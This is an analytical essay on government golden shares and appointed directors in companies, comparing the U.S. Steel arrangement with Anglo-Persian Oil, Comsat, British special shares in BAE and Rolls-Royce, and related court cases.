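U.S. Steel and the United Steelworkers reached a tentative agreement in November. According to Boursorama's *U.S. Steel et le syndicat United Steelworkers parviennent à un accord provisoire*, it covers about 11,200 workers for four years and raises pay by about 19.25 percent in total, with a $4,000 bonus if members ratify it. In July, the company had offered 18 percent over five years. Under the agreement, the company also promised to invest $4.5 billion at plants where the union represents the workers. In WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement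 with US Steel on new contract* (2026), the union says this commitment gives its members more security than the national security agreement alone. Some of the money may be part of the $11 billion that Nippon Steel had already promised, but the contract, unlike the golden share, ties it to the union's own plants.

Cleveland-Cliffs offers a rough comparison, since it negotiated with the same union at the same time but has no golden share. It settled first, also with a four-year contract. Inside INdiana Business' *Cleveland-Cliffs, United Steelworkers reach agreement on labor contracts* (2026) reports a base wage increase of more than 18 percent and a promise to invest in its plants. The similarity suggests that the share had little effect on pay, but does not prove it. The union usually seeks similar terms from both companies, and one expert in the Bloomberg Law article expected the protections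 at U.S. Steel to strengthen the union's bargaining position at Cleveland-Cliffs too.

### Section 721 and the *Ralls* case

The government's legal authority comes from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law under which CFIUS reviews foreign acquisitions. Section 721 allows the executive branch to "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce" conditions on a deal that threatens national security. The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that a challenge to the golden share would probably fail, for three reasons.

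First, courts cannot review the President's finding that a deal is a threat, and the statute lets him consider any factor he thinks appropriate. Second, courts can review the terms of a security agreement, but they would ask whether the terms resolve the national security concern, which the executive branch defines. Third, the golden share does not seem to infringe any constitutional right that courts have recognised for companies.

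The third point draws on *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, a 2014 D.C. Circuit decision about a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up its wind-farm projects in Oregon. The court declined to review his judgment of the threat, but it rejected the government's claim that his actions were entirely beyond review. It held that a company must be told of the official action, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it. The comment finds no sign that Trump's administration denied U.S. Steel these rights. Even if it had, the government could hold a new hearing and reach the same result.

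The argument is persuasive as a prediction, partly because hardly anyone is well placed to sue. Nippon Steel wanted the acquisition and accepted the terms, and it would risk losing the company if it challenged them. But the full text of the agreement is secret, which limits the comment's analysis. The minimum price for spot sales is also an odd remedy for a threat from foreign ownership, and a judge who examined each condition separately might question its connection to national security.

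### The policy case and its critics

In defence of golden shares, the comment points out that a company can refuse one by abandoning its deal, and that many of the U.S. Steel terms have appeared in earlier CFIUS agreements. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on foreign investment, told S&P Global that the arrangement was "not that different from what CFIUS often does". CFIUS's report for 2023 lists measures such as keeping operations in the United States, guaranteeing supplies to the government and putting a government-approved director on the board. But Plotinsky knew of no earlier case in which a company had issued stock to the government or had to promise capital spending.

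Critics say the national security justification was weak from the start. Techdirt quotes the trade specialist Scott Lincicome, who wrote that the US military needs very little domestic steel and gets none of it from U.S. Steel. If he is right, the conditions mainly protect jobs and investment, and a president could demand similar promises from almost any foreign buyer. Techdirt's own main objection is that the power is personal. It compares the arrangement to a kleptocracy and notes that Senator Lindsey Graham had recently promised a bill to remove companies with Chinese golden shares from American stock exchanges.

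Trump's delegation to Kimmitt answers part of this criticism, since a department official now handles the consents. But Trump can withdraw the delegation at any time. The charter also sets no standard for granting or refusing consent, so a president could grant it in exchange for a political favour. A president would be especially tempted to use the vetoes on pay cuts and plant closures before an election.

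Sarah Bauerle Danzman, in an article for the Atlantic Council, calls the government's options for enforcing its rights "relatively weak". The charter makes any act without the required consent void from the beginning. That works well against a merger or a change of name, which exist only as legal acts, but badly against a plant closure, because a court that declares the decision void still has to get the company to bring back the workers and restart the furnaces.

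The government could fine the companies, as CFIUS fined T-Mobile. It could also try to force Nippon Steel to sell U.S. Steel under Trump's order, which prohibits the acquisition if the companies stop complying. A forced sale would be a huge penalty for closing one plant, and U.S. Steel could lose the investment that the agreement was supposed to secure. A president would have good reason to hesitate, and Nippon Steel would know this. So Danzman's doubts are reasonable for small or gradual breaches, though the threat was enough at Granite City.

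### Intel and other federal stakes

The government has more say in how U.S. Steel is run than in how Intel is run, even though it owns no economic interest in U.S. Steel. It has a director at U.S. Steel and can veto a list of decisions. In August 2025 it became the largest shareholder in Intel, a chipmaker, by acquiring about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, but it did not get a seat on the board.

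The two arrangements also give the government different incentives. The government gains financially if Intel's shares rise, so it has some reason to want what other shareholders want, but it gains nothing from U.S. Steel's profits. If it forces U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open, Nippon Steel bears the cost. The golden share is therefore more purely a policy tool, but also easier to overuse.

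Intel was one of several such investments. The Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, America's leading miner of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and weapons. By November 2025 *The New York Times* put the total at "$10 billion and counting". Federal stakes in AI companies have since been proposed. Such a stake comes with a board seat only if the government negotiates one, which it did not do at Intel.

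## Anglo-Persian Oil and Comsat: directors named by the government

The US government intervened at Sprint, TikTok and U.S. Steel because of a foreign buyer. Governments have also appointed directors at domestically owned companies. Britain did so at the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1914, when it bought a majority of the shares and gave its two directors a veto over the board. The United States did so at the satellite company Comsat in the 1960s, though it owned no shares and its three directors had only ordinary votes.

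### A majority stake for naval fuel

Before the First World War, the Royal Navy was converting its ships from coal to oil, which Britain hardly produced. Anglo-Persian had found oil in south-western Persia (now Iran) but needed capital to expand. On 20 May 1914, it agreed to sell the government a large stake. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, arranged to buy the company's oil.

According to The Spectator (1914), the British government was to put £2,000,000 into Anglo-Persian's ordinary shares, £1,000 into preference shares and £199,000 into debentures, which came to about 46 percent of the company's enlarged capital of £4,799,000. The government's share of the votes was larger, because debentures are loans and normally carry no votes. Iran Chamber Society's *History of Iran* puts its stake at 51 percent of the shares.

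The Times welcomed the deal. *Oil for British Navy*, a New Zealand newspaper report from July 1914, quotes its view that the Admiralty would gain secure access to oil around the Persian Gulf and a stronger position in negotiations with other producers. The report also mentions a precedent, the Suez Canal Company, in which Britain had bought a large minority stake in 1875. The Auckland Star's *British Oilfields* (1914) describes a June meeting at which members of the oil trade protested that the agreement would injure the industry and hold back promising oil regions under the British flag. The House of Commons approved the purchase later that month by 254 votes to 18.

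Although a majority shareholder can normally choose the whole board, the government had a reason to want special directors as well. English courts had limited what a majority could do between elections. In *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame* (1906), most of the shareholders voted to sell the business and the directors refused. The Court of Appeal sided with the directors because the company's articles of association (its internal rules) left such decisions to the board. At Anglo-Persian, the government had a veto written into the articles, so it could stop a single decision without dismissing the directors who had made it.

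The first two government directors were Lord Inchcape, a shipping magnate, and Admiral Sir Edmond Slade, who had recently led an Admiralty mission to inspect the company's oilfields in Persia.

### The Bradbury letter

The new Article 91A let either government director block any resolution at a board or committee meeting, and Article 96 made both of them members of every committee. These articles protected them from the two main weaknesses of an ordinary nominee's position, being outvoted on the board and being bypassed when the board delegates a decision.

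The Treasury accepted that the other directors and the shareholders needed some protection against such a wide power. On the day of the agreement, it wrote to the company to explain how the government intended to use the veto. The letter takes its usual name from Sir John Bradbury, one of the Treasury's most senior officials. Hansard (1929), the official record of Parliament, prints it in full. The government did not propose to use the veto except on "matters of general policy", such as:

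- the company's activities where they affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the company's business or a change in its status
- new exploitation and the sites of wells
- sales of crude or fuel oil to foreigners, and unusually large or long contracts with anyone else that might endanger supplies to the Admiralty

Even a management decision such as where to drill a well could have diplomatic consequences in Persia, where Russia regarded the north as its sphere of influence. The government promised to interfere in ordinary commercial business only as far as these aims required and to consider the company's financial interests. It gave the same assurances for the company's subsidiaries.

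The letter is a weak legal commitment. The Treasury refused to enter into "any binding agreement" about the veto and thought that narrowing the veto itself would be neither prudent nor practicable. The words "such as" also leave the letter's list open. By contrast, the U.S. Steel charter has a list of decisions that binds both sides, and it gives no veto over anything else. Anglo-Persian's other shareholders had to trust the government to restrain itself, but the government could respond to a danger that nobody had thought of in 1914.

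The other directors could appeal against a veto, but only to the Treasury and the Admiralty. The appeal was hardly independent, because these were the departments behind the government's directors. Still, a veto could not take effect until the departments had considered the question, so a government director could not permanently block a decision on his own judgment.

For example, an American buyer might have offered a high price for half of the company's oil for ten years. If the board had voted to accept and Slade had blocked the resolution, the other directors could have appealed. The Admiralty would have wanted to keep the oil for the navy, while the Treasury might have preferred the dividends from a profitable sale. The letter does not explain how the two departments would have settled the disagreement.

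The appeal probably also made the government directors' position easier. Like other directors, they had a duty to the company, yet under Article 91A they were expected to block profitable business for reasons of state. An appeal moved the final decision to two departments that owed the company no such duty. The shareholders had accepted the veto in the articles, so they could not easily complain that a director had betrayed them by using it.

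The government also had a conflict of interest, because it was both the company's majority owner and its largest prospective customer. The Admiralty's price was confidential. If the Admiralty negotiated a price that reduced the company's profit by £1,000, the government would indirectly lose about £510 as owner of 51 percent of the shares, and the other shareholders would lose £490. The navy would save the full £1,000, so the government as a whole would gain £490 at the other shareholders' expense. The Bradbury letter did little to prevent a government director from helping the navy by arguing for the lower price.

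### How the government used its position

No formal use of the veto is known, but managers who expect a veto may drop a plan or discuss it with the government first. U.S. Steel, for example, gave way over Granite City without a formal refusal. At Anglo-Persian, however, it is hard to separate the effect of the veto from that of the government's shares. In the 1920s, the oil companies Royal Dutch-Shell and Burmah wanted to combine their businesses with Anglo-Persian. The plan required the government to give up its stake, and the government blocked it by refusing, without needing a director's veto.

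A government director can also take the company's side in discussions with ministers. In July 1918, Slade, who was still on the board, wrote a paper urging the government to secure control of oil in Persia and Mesopotamia (now Iraq). Anglo-Persian had interests in both, so the policy would benefit the company. Ministers therefore had reason to seek a second opinion, even though Slade may have been right about the navy's needs and knew far more about oil than most officials.

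The Bradbury letter became public only in March 1929, during a dispute about the price of petrol. Critics had suggested that the government make Anglo-Persian charge less. The Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the Commons that British prices were no higher than world prices and that recent increases did not discriminate against Britain. He saw no need to act, but he referred to the 1914 assurance and published the letter so that members could read its exact terms.

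Even if Baldwin had wanted to intervene, the veto would have been a poor way to do it. A government director could have blocked a price increase but could not have outvoted the rest of the board to cut prices. To do that, the government would have had to use its shares to elect directors who favoured lower prices.

Members of Parliament also asked how ministers had checked the figures, which came from the oil companies. The government defended Anglo-Persian's prices and replied that "a perfectly competent Department" had examined the figures. Winston Churchill, who had championed the purchase as head of the Admiralty in 1914 and was now Chancellor of the Exchequer, answered a question about the petrol duty in the same exchange. According to Hansard, neither he nor Baldwin mentioned the government's two directors, although the government had been represented on the board for 15 years and its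 directors presumably had access to the company's accounts. The two ministers may have wanted to keep the directors' confidential knowledge out of a public argument.

### The nationalisation of 1951

The company's worst crisis arose from its relations with Iran. Its original concession gave the Iranian government 16 percent of net profits, but a new concession in 1933 based the payments mainly on the amount of oil. The company became Anglo-Iranian in 1935, and after the Second World War it paid more in British taxes than it paid to Iran. In December 1950 American oil companies agreed to share their profits in Saudi Arabia equally with the Saudi government. Anglo-Iranian was slow to offer similar terms, and in 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry.

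Many critics, including some British officials, blamed the company's management for offering Iran too little too late. The government's directors could veto board decisions on foreign policy, the first subject on the Bradbury letter's list, but Article 91A gave them no way to make the board improve its offer, as ministers wanted. The government could have used its shares to replace the other directors, but that would have been a drastic step in the middle of a negotiation. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a veto than against the two men who held it.

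Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice and argued, among other things, that the 1933 concession was also an agreement between the two states. In July 1952 the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. It regarded the concession as a contract between Iran and a foreign company, not a treaty. The British government was not a party to the contract, even though it owned shares in the company and appointed some of its directors.

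### Comsat and an earlier American attempt

The United States had appointed directors to a private company long before Comsat. An Act of 1862 let the President appoint two of the 15 directors of the Union Pacific, which was building part of the first transcontinental railway with federal loans and land. A second Act raised this to five of 20 in 1864. The government's directors did not stop the company's insiders from awarding inflated construction contracts to Crédit Mobilier, a firm the insiders also controlled. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, describes how the contracts enriched the directors at the railway's expense. In 1872 news broke that influential politicians had received Crédit Mobilier stock. *Credit Mobilier Investigation*, a U.S. House of Representatives committee report from February 1873, examines allegations that Oakes Ames,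 a congressman from Massachusetts, had used the stock to bribe other members. The House censured Ames and another congressman, James Brooks, who had been one of the government's directors at the Union Pacific.

Ninety years later, Congress had to decide who should own America's part of a worldwide satellite system. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, describes the result as a compromise. Congress neither gave the system exclusively to the telephone and telegraph companies, known as carriers, nor excluded them. It also rejected ownership by a single company and every form of government ownership or operation. Comsat was a new kind of company, with both carriers and ordinary investors as shareholders.

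The President initially chose Comsat's whole board. Under the 1962 Act, as the U.S. Congress originally passed it, he appointed the people who set up the company, with the Senate's consent, and they served as directors until the shareholders' first annual meeting. Kennedy asked Philip Graham, publisher of *The Washington Post*, to chair them temporarily. The Department of Justice reserved the company's name and offered its lawyers' help, and the President had to approve the articles of incorporation. After the shareholders' first meeting, the President appointed three of the 15 directors. According to the White House (1975), the carriers elected six of the others and the remaining shareholders elected six.

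### What three votes in fifteen could do

Comsat's three presidential directors held a fifth of the seats but potentially had more than a fifth of the influence. A majority was eight votes, which neither group of six could reach alone. Voting together, the presidential directors could give either group a majority of nine to six. Any two of the three groups could outvote the third, so if every group always voted as a block, the three presidential directors would have had as much voting power as the six carrier directors.

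The presidential directors could affect the result only when the shareholders' two groups disagreed, because together those groups had 12 votes. The law also did not require the presidential directors to vote together, and they came from quite different backgrounds.

In an interview published by COMSAT History, Comsat's first president, Joseph Charyk, recalls that the carriers' directors abstained from detailed discussions of how to enter the domestic American market, where the carriers had their own business to protect. If all six left a meeting, nine directors would remain and five votes would be a majority. The three presidential directors would then need two allies instead of five.

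A carrier's director could leave the room when his employer would profit from the decision. It is harder to say when a presidential director should do so. If the President's appointees had to leave whenever the government had an interest, they would miss discussions of military contracts or agreements with foreign governments, the decisions for which a government is most likely to want someone on the board. The Anglo-Persian articles avoided this difficulty by openly giving the government's directors a role in protecting its interests.

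### Whom Comsat's directors served

Comsat's first three presidential directors, in 1964, were Frederic Donner, chairman of General Motors; George Meany, leader of America's main trade union federation; and Clark Kerr, president of the University of California. They seem to have been chosen to represent business, labour and education. None of them was a government official, unlike the director Trump named at U.S. Steel.

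The presidential appointees served three-year terms, while the shareholders elected their directors annually. President Ford's White House announced in 1975 that Donner would serve until 1977, 13 years after his first appointment by Lyndon Johnson, a president of the other party. Later appointments could be more political. Ronald Reagan chose Justin Dart, a businessman and old friend. The White House's *Nomination of Neal B. Freeman To Be a Member of the Board* then named Dart's successor. Freeman produced a public television series and had been Washington editor of the conservative magazine *National Review*. Such people could bring useful outside experience to the board, but they were probably less able than an engineer to advise a president on satellite technology.

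The 1962 Act placed Comsat under the District of Columbia's ordinary company law, except where the Act provided otherwise. It gave the directors appointed by the President no special duty to him and no separate instructions about the public interest. Their legal position was therefore much the same as that of the other 12 directors.

Charles Elson, an expert on corporate governance, raises the two-masters objection to government representatives in an article published by the Delaware law firm Young Conaway (2017). He calls their position a "fiduciary bind". As an example of the pressure they face, he cites General Motors, which politicians pressed to keep facilities open to save jobs in a particular congressional district.

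The objection applies less to Comsat. Donner, Meany and Kerr did not depend on the President for a living, and a three-year term gave them some protection if they displeased him. But this independence also made them less useful to the government, because a president could not count on them to follow his policy. In a disagreement, they could reply that their duty was to the company.

The government had more direct ways to influence Comsat. *Public Law 87-624*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1962, required the President to provide for "continuous review" of the satellite system's development and operation, including Comsat's activities. It also required him to supervise the company's dealings with foreign governments so that they fitted American foreign policy. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the company from violating the Act, and Congress reserved the right to change or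 repeal the Act at any time.

A President who disliked Comsat's proposed agreement with a foreign government could use his statutory powers to object openly, so he did not need a director to vote against it or report on it in secret. The presidential directors could still hear about a plan early and question it, but they were not the government's main protection. This may be why Congress gave the three of them ordinary votes and no veto.

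Comsat's government-appointed seats were more secure than seats created by a private contract, because shareholders could not vote to abolish them, though Congress could. In 2000 Congress changed the law so that Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, could buy the whole company.

### When a company becomes part of the government

Appointing directors can also change a company's legal obligations to the public. The American Constitution's protection of free speech restrains the government but generally not private companies, so a private company may refuse an advertisement because it dislikes the message, while a government agency usually may not. If a company with directors appointed by the president counts as part of the government, it loses some of the freedom its private competitors have.

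The Supreme Court considered this question in a case about Amtrak, the national passenger railway. Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, sued Amtrak after it rejected one of them because it was political. The trial court found that Amtrak's close ties to the government made it a government actor. The appeals court disagreed, partly because Amtrak is not a government agency under the law that created it.

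In *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision by eight votes to one. It held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if three conditions are met:

1. The government created the corporation by a special law.
2. It did so to further governmental objectives.
3. It keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

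Congress had created Amtrak in 1970 to keep passenger trains from disappearing, and the President appointed most of its board, so Amtrak met all three conditions.

Congress could still use the statement that Amtrak was not an agency to decide whether laws about federal agencies applied to Amtrak, and to deny it privileges such as the government's immunity from lawsuits. But Congress could not use the statement to remove other people's constitutional rights. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the government could escape its most serious obligations simply by setting up a corporation.

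Comsat met the first condition, since Congress had created it by a special law, and probably the second, because the law was meant to establish a national satellite system. It failed the third because the President appointed only three of the 15 directors, well short of a majority, and his power to choose the entire first board was temporary. The Union Pacific would also have failed the third condition, even after the President's share of the board rose to five of 20 directors.

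The word "permanent" matters because the government sometimes takes control of a company for a limited time. Congress set up Conrail, a freight railway, in the 1970s to take over several bankrupt lines. The government could appoint most of its board while it had large federal debts, but control would pass to the shareholders as those debts fell. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court held that Conrail was not part of the government. It observed that the federal directors, like the others, were responsible for running the company at a profit for its shareholders. The Court distinguished that decision in *Lebron* without overruling it.

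Appointing a majority of directors is therefore a useful dividing line, but the Court has also looked at other kinds of control. Congress had given Amtrak a part in writing performance standards for passenger trains, and freight railways objected that a private company should not have regulatory power over them. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court again treated Amtrak as governmental, this time for a different purpose. The government owned most of its stock, the President appointed most of the board, and the executive branch understood that he could dismiss those directors at will. The Court also noted that Congress and the President specified many of Amtrak's daily operations and, for practical purposes, set its budget.

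The *Lebron* test works less well when the government holds a veto. A government could appoint only one director in 15 but let that director block any decision, as either government director could at Anglo-Persian. The government would then have great power over the company, but the company would fail the test's condition that the government appoint a majority of the board. If the company had also begun as an ordinary private business, it would fail the first condition too. U.S. Steel fails both, since Congress did not create it and the government chooses only one director.

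Such a company could still face a constitutional claim over a particular decision. American courts can hold the government responsible for a private company's act if officials coerced or significantly encouraged the company to do it. A private satellite company's refusal to carry a broadcaster would probably remain a private decision if a government director had persuaded the board that carrying it was bad for business. The broadcaster would have a much stronger case if officials had used a veto to keep it off the satellite because they disliked its politics, even if the government appointed only one director.

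## British golden shares and the European court's limits on them

In the 1980s the British government sold many of the companies it owned, but in some of them it kept a single special share, normally worth £1. This share let ministers control a few decisions after giving up ownership. At Anglo-Persian Oil, by contrast, the government had bought most of the shares and named two directors.

### Why privatisation produced special shares

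Margaret Thatcher's government wanted private investors to own and run these companies, but it worried that a foreign group or a domestic rival might buy one soon after its flotation, perhaps cheaply. Ministers could have prevented this by keeping a large shareholding, but that would have defeated much of the purpose of the sale.

A company could limit foreign shareholdings in its articles of association, but shareholders can normally change a British company's articles with 75 percent of the votes cast, and a determined buyer might persuade them to delete the limit. The special share lets the minister block this. Under the articles, any change to certain clauses counts as a change to the special share's rights, so it needs the minister's written consent as well as the shareholders' votes.

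Some of these shares were temporary, meant to give a newly private company time to establish itself. But those in British Aerospace, now BAE Systems, and the engine maker Rolls-Royce have lasted for decades. BAE builds Britain's nuclear submarines, and Rolls-Royce makes their reactors.

### What the shares in BAE and Rolls-Royce do

BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) are the company's current rules, which shareholders last amended in May 2025. Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* set out similar protections, but shareholders replaced the version described here in May 2024. Some details may have changed, though any change to the protected clauses needed the government's consent. Rolls-Royce's *Voting Rights and Capital* (2026) lists the special share as still in issue on 31 March 2026.

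| Subject | BAE Systems | Rolls-Royce, before May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest holding for one foreign investor | 15 percent of the votes | Just under 15 percent of the votes |
| British directors | More than half the board | At least half the board |
| Chief executive | Must be British | Must be a British, American or EU citizen |
| Chair | Must be British if the post is an executive one | Must be British if the chief executive is not; otherwise may also be American or an EU citizen |
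| Selling parts of the business | No government consent needed | Consent needed to sell a quarter or more of the submarine reactor business or of the whole group |
| Voluntary winding up | No government consent needed | Consent needed |

Neither share carries a vote or a right to profits. The minister may attend general meetings of both companies, but at BAE may speak only when the meeting is dealing with one of the protected clauses. Rolls-Royce had no such restriction. The government can give up either share at any time and get its £1 back.

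### How the 15 percent limit works

The companies' own directors enforce the limit on foreign holdings. Suppose a French investor raises its stake in BAE from 14 to 17 percent. The directors must order it to sell enough shares to return to 15 percent, normally within 21 days. The shares covered by the order lose their voting rights immediately. If the investor doesn't sell, the directors sell the shares at the best price they can reasonably get and pay the investor the proceeds without interest.

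Rolls-Royce had much the same procedure, except that the votes on the affected shares passed to the chair of the shareholders' meeting, who could use them as he pleased. In a close contest over the company's future, the chair might have gained a large block of votes from the investor the company was trying to restrain.

The definition of a foreign investor matters because a foreign group can easily set up a British company to buy shares. BAE Systems treats a British company as foreign if foreigners hold more than 30 percent of its votes or make up at least a third of its directors. The Rolls-Royce text joins these two tests with "and" instead of "or". Read literally, this would let a British company with an entirely British board buy a large stake even if foreigners owned most of its shares. This may be careless drafting, since the same text uses "and" in a list of alternatives that no single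 body could meet at once.

The limit applies to each investor separately, so seven unrelated foreign funds could each own 14 percent of BAE and together hold 98 percent. But if they agreed how to vote, each fund would count under the articles as having an interest in the others' shares and would exceed the limit.

Until 2002 BAE also had a 49.5 percent limit on total foreign shareholdings. BAE Systems (2002) announced in March of that year that the government had agreed to abolish it. Foreign investors already held 48.79 percent, so the company was close to having to order some of them to sell. The chairman, Sir Richard Evans, welcomed the change, saying it reflected BAE's development into a more global business.

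In the same announcement, the government agreed to remove the provisions for a Government Director from BAE's articles and gave up a rule that every executive director had to be British. The current articles contain neither. Britain therefore could have put its own appointee on the board of its largest defence manufacturer, but chose to rely on nationality rules and a shareholding limit instead.

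### Nationality rules in the boardroom

BAE's rules also bar directors from doing business at a meeting unless more than half of those present and entitled to vote are British, so foreign directors cannot take a decision while too many of their British colleagues are away. If BAE had six British directors and five foreign ones, all present, one British director could stop the meeting by walking out, because only five of the remaining ten would be British.

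If too many British directors leave the board, the foreign directors who joined most recently lose their seats until the British are in the majority again. With four British directors and five foreign ones, the two newest foreign directors would have to leave, unless all the directors agreed on a different order. Rolls-Royce allowed the board three months to correct such an imbalance.

These rules do not specify what a British director should do on the board. The director does not represent the government, report to it or need its approval. Unlike DCSA's rules for outside directors, BAE's protected clauses require only citizenship. A British citizen with close business links to a foreign government could satisfy them.

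When Rolls-Royce's chief executive was not British, the board had to set up a UK security committee for matters that required a security clearance. The committee consisted of all the British directors who held the necessary clearances. The head of the submarine reactor business also had to be British.

This meant that an American could run Rolls-Royce but could not sit on the committee that dealt with its most sensitive British work. The government did not choose the committee's members, but it could influence who served by granting or refusing clearances. The committee resembled the Government Security Committee at an American contractor, but the articles did not require it to send the government an annual report, and it existed only while the company had a foreign chief executive.

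### Consent to disposals

Rolls-Royce needed the government's written consent before it sold a "material part" of its submarine reactor business. A part counted as material if it represented at least 25 percent of the business's net assets or average profits over three years, or if the sale price reached 25 percent of its net assets. The same test applied to the group as a whole.

In a hypothetical case where the reactor business had net assets of £800 million, Rolls-Royce could sell a workshop for £150 million without the government's consent, provided that the workshop accounted for less than a quarter of the assets and profits. It would need consent if the price were £200 million. It could not avoid the rule by splitting the workshop into three connected sales of £70 million each, because the articles required connected sales to be added together. Issuing new shares in a subsidiary to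 an outsider also counted as a disposal if Rolls-Royce lost control of the subsidiary as a result. If the company and the government disagreed about the value, the government could ask the company's auditors to decide.

The rule still left gaps. Closing a factory or letting an experienced design team break up is not obviously a disposal. The U.S. Steel charter addresses the first gap by restricting closures. A percentage test can also miss a small unit that makes an irreplaceable component, because a company's accounts measure the unit's commercial value and not its importance to a submarine.

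BAE has no equivalent clause. A foreign company could not buy control of BAE, but the special share would not stop BAE from selling it the submarine yard. To block such a sale, the government would have to rely on its position as the customer or on its general powers over takeovers.

Both sets of articles let the directors suspend or modify the protected clauses by regulation, as long as the minister approves. This lets the company deal with an unforeseen problem without waiting for a shareholder vote. The directors cannot use this power to lower the foreign limit below 15 percent, which protects investors who bought shares on that understanding.

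### QinetiQ

The Ministry of Defence has a special share with wider powers in QinetiQ, a defence research company that it floated in 2006. QinetiQ came out of the ministry's laboratories and runs test ranges that the armed forces still use. It also advises the ministry on equipment that other companies sell, so a company bidding to supply equipment could use a stake in QinetiQ to influence how its own products are judged.

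The share lets the ministry veto a transaction or activity that it thinks would give someone unacceptable influence over QinetiQ, contrary to Britain's defence or security interests. The ministry can also require the company to maintain a system for managing conflicts of interest, and has the right to buy certain strategic assets, such as test facilities, if QinetiQ wants to sell them.

A right to buy is useful when a veto might not be enough. If QinetiQ no longer wanted to run a loss-making range, the ministry could forbid the sale, but it might then depend on an unwilling owner. With a right to buy, the ministry could keep the range available, at a cost to the taxpayer.

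### Britoil and Jaguar

Two takeovers in the 1980s showed that a special share protects a company only if ministers want to use it.

Britoil, which produced oil from the North Sea, had a special share that allowed the government to outvote the other shareholders if someone tried to take control. The special share did not prevent anyone from buying the company's other shares. In December 1987 BP, the former Anglo-Persian, began a bid for Britoil. The Treasury at first indicated that it would use its powers to keep BP from controlling the board, but BP kept buying shares.

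By the end of February 1988, BP had given assurances about Britoil's future, including its operations in Scotland, and the Treasury had let the takeover go ahead. Holding out for long would have been awkward, since BP would have owned nearly all of Britoil while the government decided who ran it. BP was also a British company, so the takeover did not put North Sea oil under foreign control. The golden share gave the government some bargaining power, much as the threat of a veto later did at U.S. Steel, but it did not keep Britoil independent.

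Jaguar's special share protected a 15 percent limit on any one shareholding and was due to expire at the end of 1990. In autumn 1989, Ford and General Motors were both interested in the carmaker. Jaguar's management favoured a partnership with General Motors and might have hoped the limit would hold off a full takeover while they negotiated.

On 31 October the Trade and Industry Secretary, Nicholas Ridley, announced that the government would not insist on the limit if shareholders voted to remove it. Ford agreed to buy Jaguar two days later for about £1.6 billion. Ridley believed that the owners should decide the company's future. He also had little to gain from waiting, because the protection had only 14 months left and Jaguar needed money to develop new models.

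In both cases the government gave up powers it still had, so it would be unfair to call either a technical failure. Managers, employees and other shareholders could not rely on those powers, because ministers decided whether to use them. The same is true of BAE today. If a foreign buyer made an attractive offer, the minister could consent to removing the 15 percent limit, and BAE's articles give no criteria for that decision.

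BAE's limit also would not apply to a buyer like BP in the Britoil case if the buyer counted as British under the articles. Ministers would have to use competition or national security law to stop such a takeover.

### From special shares to conditions on deals

Special shares could protect only companies in which the government had arranged to hold one, usually when it privatised them. Britain's defence industry also included many businesses that the state had never owned, such as Cobham, which was known for its air-to-air refuelling equipment.

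When the American private equity firm Advent International agreed to buy Cobham for about £4 billion in 2019, the government used the Enterprise Act 2002, which allowed a minister to intervene in a merger on national security grounds. The minister could obtain a report from the competition authority and accept binding promises from the buyer instead of ordering a longer investigation. Andrea Leadsom, the Business Secretary, intervened in September and accepted Advent's promises in December.

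The undertakings covered protecting sensitive information and continuing to supply equipment to the armed forces. Advent also had to warn the government before it sold the business or parts of it. This duty is weaker than the consent right at Rolls-Royce, and the difference mattered because Advent began selling major parts of Cobham within about a year.

Cobham, still owned by Advent, then agreed in August 2021 to buy Ultra Electronics, which made sonar and other equipment for the Royal Navy, for about £2.6 billion. The government intervened again and took until July 2022 to accept undertakings on national security. A special share would have been simpler to enforce in one respect, because the rules would already have been in the company's articles. But conditions written for one deal can address the particular buyer, unlike a general limit on foreign holdings.

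The National Security and Investment Act 2021 replaced this use of the Enterprise Act. It came into force in January 2022 and required buyers to notify the government of certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive sectors, including defence, communications and artificial intelligence. The duty normally applies when a buyer's stake passes 25, 50 or 75 percent. A purchase completed without the required approval has no legal effect.

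The government has 30 working days after accepting a notification to decide whether to examine the deal. A full assessment can take another 30 working days, which can be extended by 45, and further if the buyer agrees. The minister can then clear the deal, or issue a final order that blocks it or imposes conditions. To issue an order, the minister must consider it necessary and proportionate to deal with a national security risk. The Act also covers smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence over a company, and some completed deals.

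A final order can affect a company's board. In January 2024 the government imposed one on the telecoms company Vodafone and its largest shareholder, e&, a group controlled by the United Arab Emirates. E& held about 14.6 percent of Vodafone, below the 25 percent threshold, but the two companies had also agreed that e& could have a seat on Vodafone's board.

Vodafone had to set up a national security committee to oversee sensitive work that could affect Britain's security. The companies also had to meet requirements on who could join Vodafone's board and how directors were appointed. The government published only a summary, so investors know much less about these requirements than about the nationality rules in BAE's articles. Secrecy may be reasonable if publishing the details would reveal a weakness in a telephone network, but it makes the arrangement hard for outsiders to assess.

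The order seems closer to the American security agreements than to a traditional British special share. It responds to a particular investor and gives a committee ongoing duties, whereas BAE's share mainly preserves a set of rules that directors enforce when someone breaks them.

### Distrigaz and Elf-Aquitaine

While Britain belonged to the European Union, its special shares also had to comply with EU law. The EU treaties protect the free movement of capital between member states. Investors may be less willing to buy shares in a company if a government can limit how many they hold or cancel the company's decisions. The European Court of Justice therefore treated such powers as restrictions that governments had to justify.

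On 4 June 2002 the court decided two cases about energy companies and reached opposite results. In both, it accepted that a government could have a legitimate interest in securing energy supplies, and considered whether the government's powers went further than that interest required.

Belgium held special shares in Distrigaz, a gas company, and in SNTC, which ran pipelines. The companies had to notify the energy minister before they sold important pipelines, pledged them as security or changed their use. The minister could oppose the plan if it threatened national energy interests.

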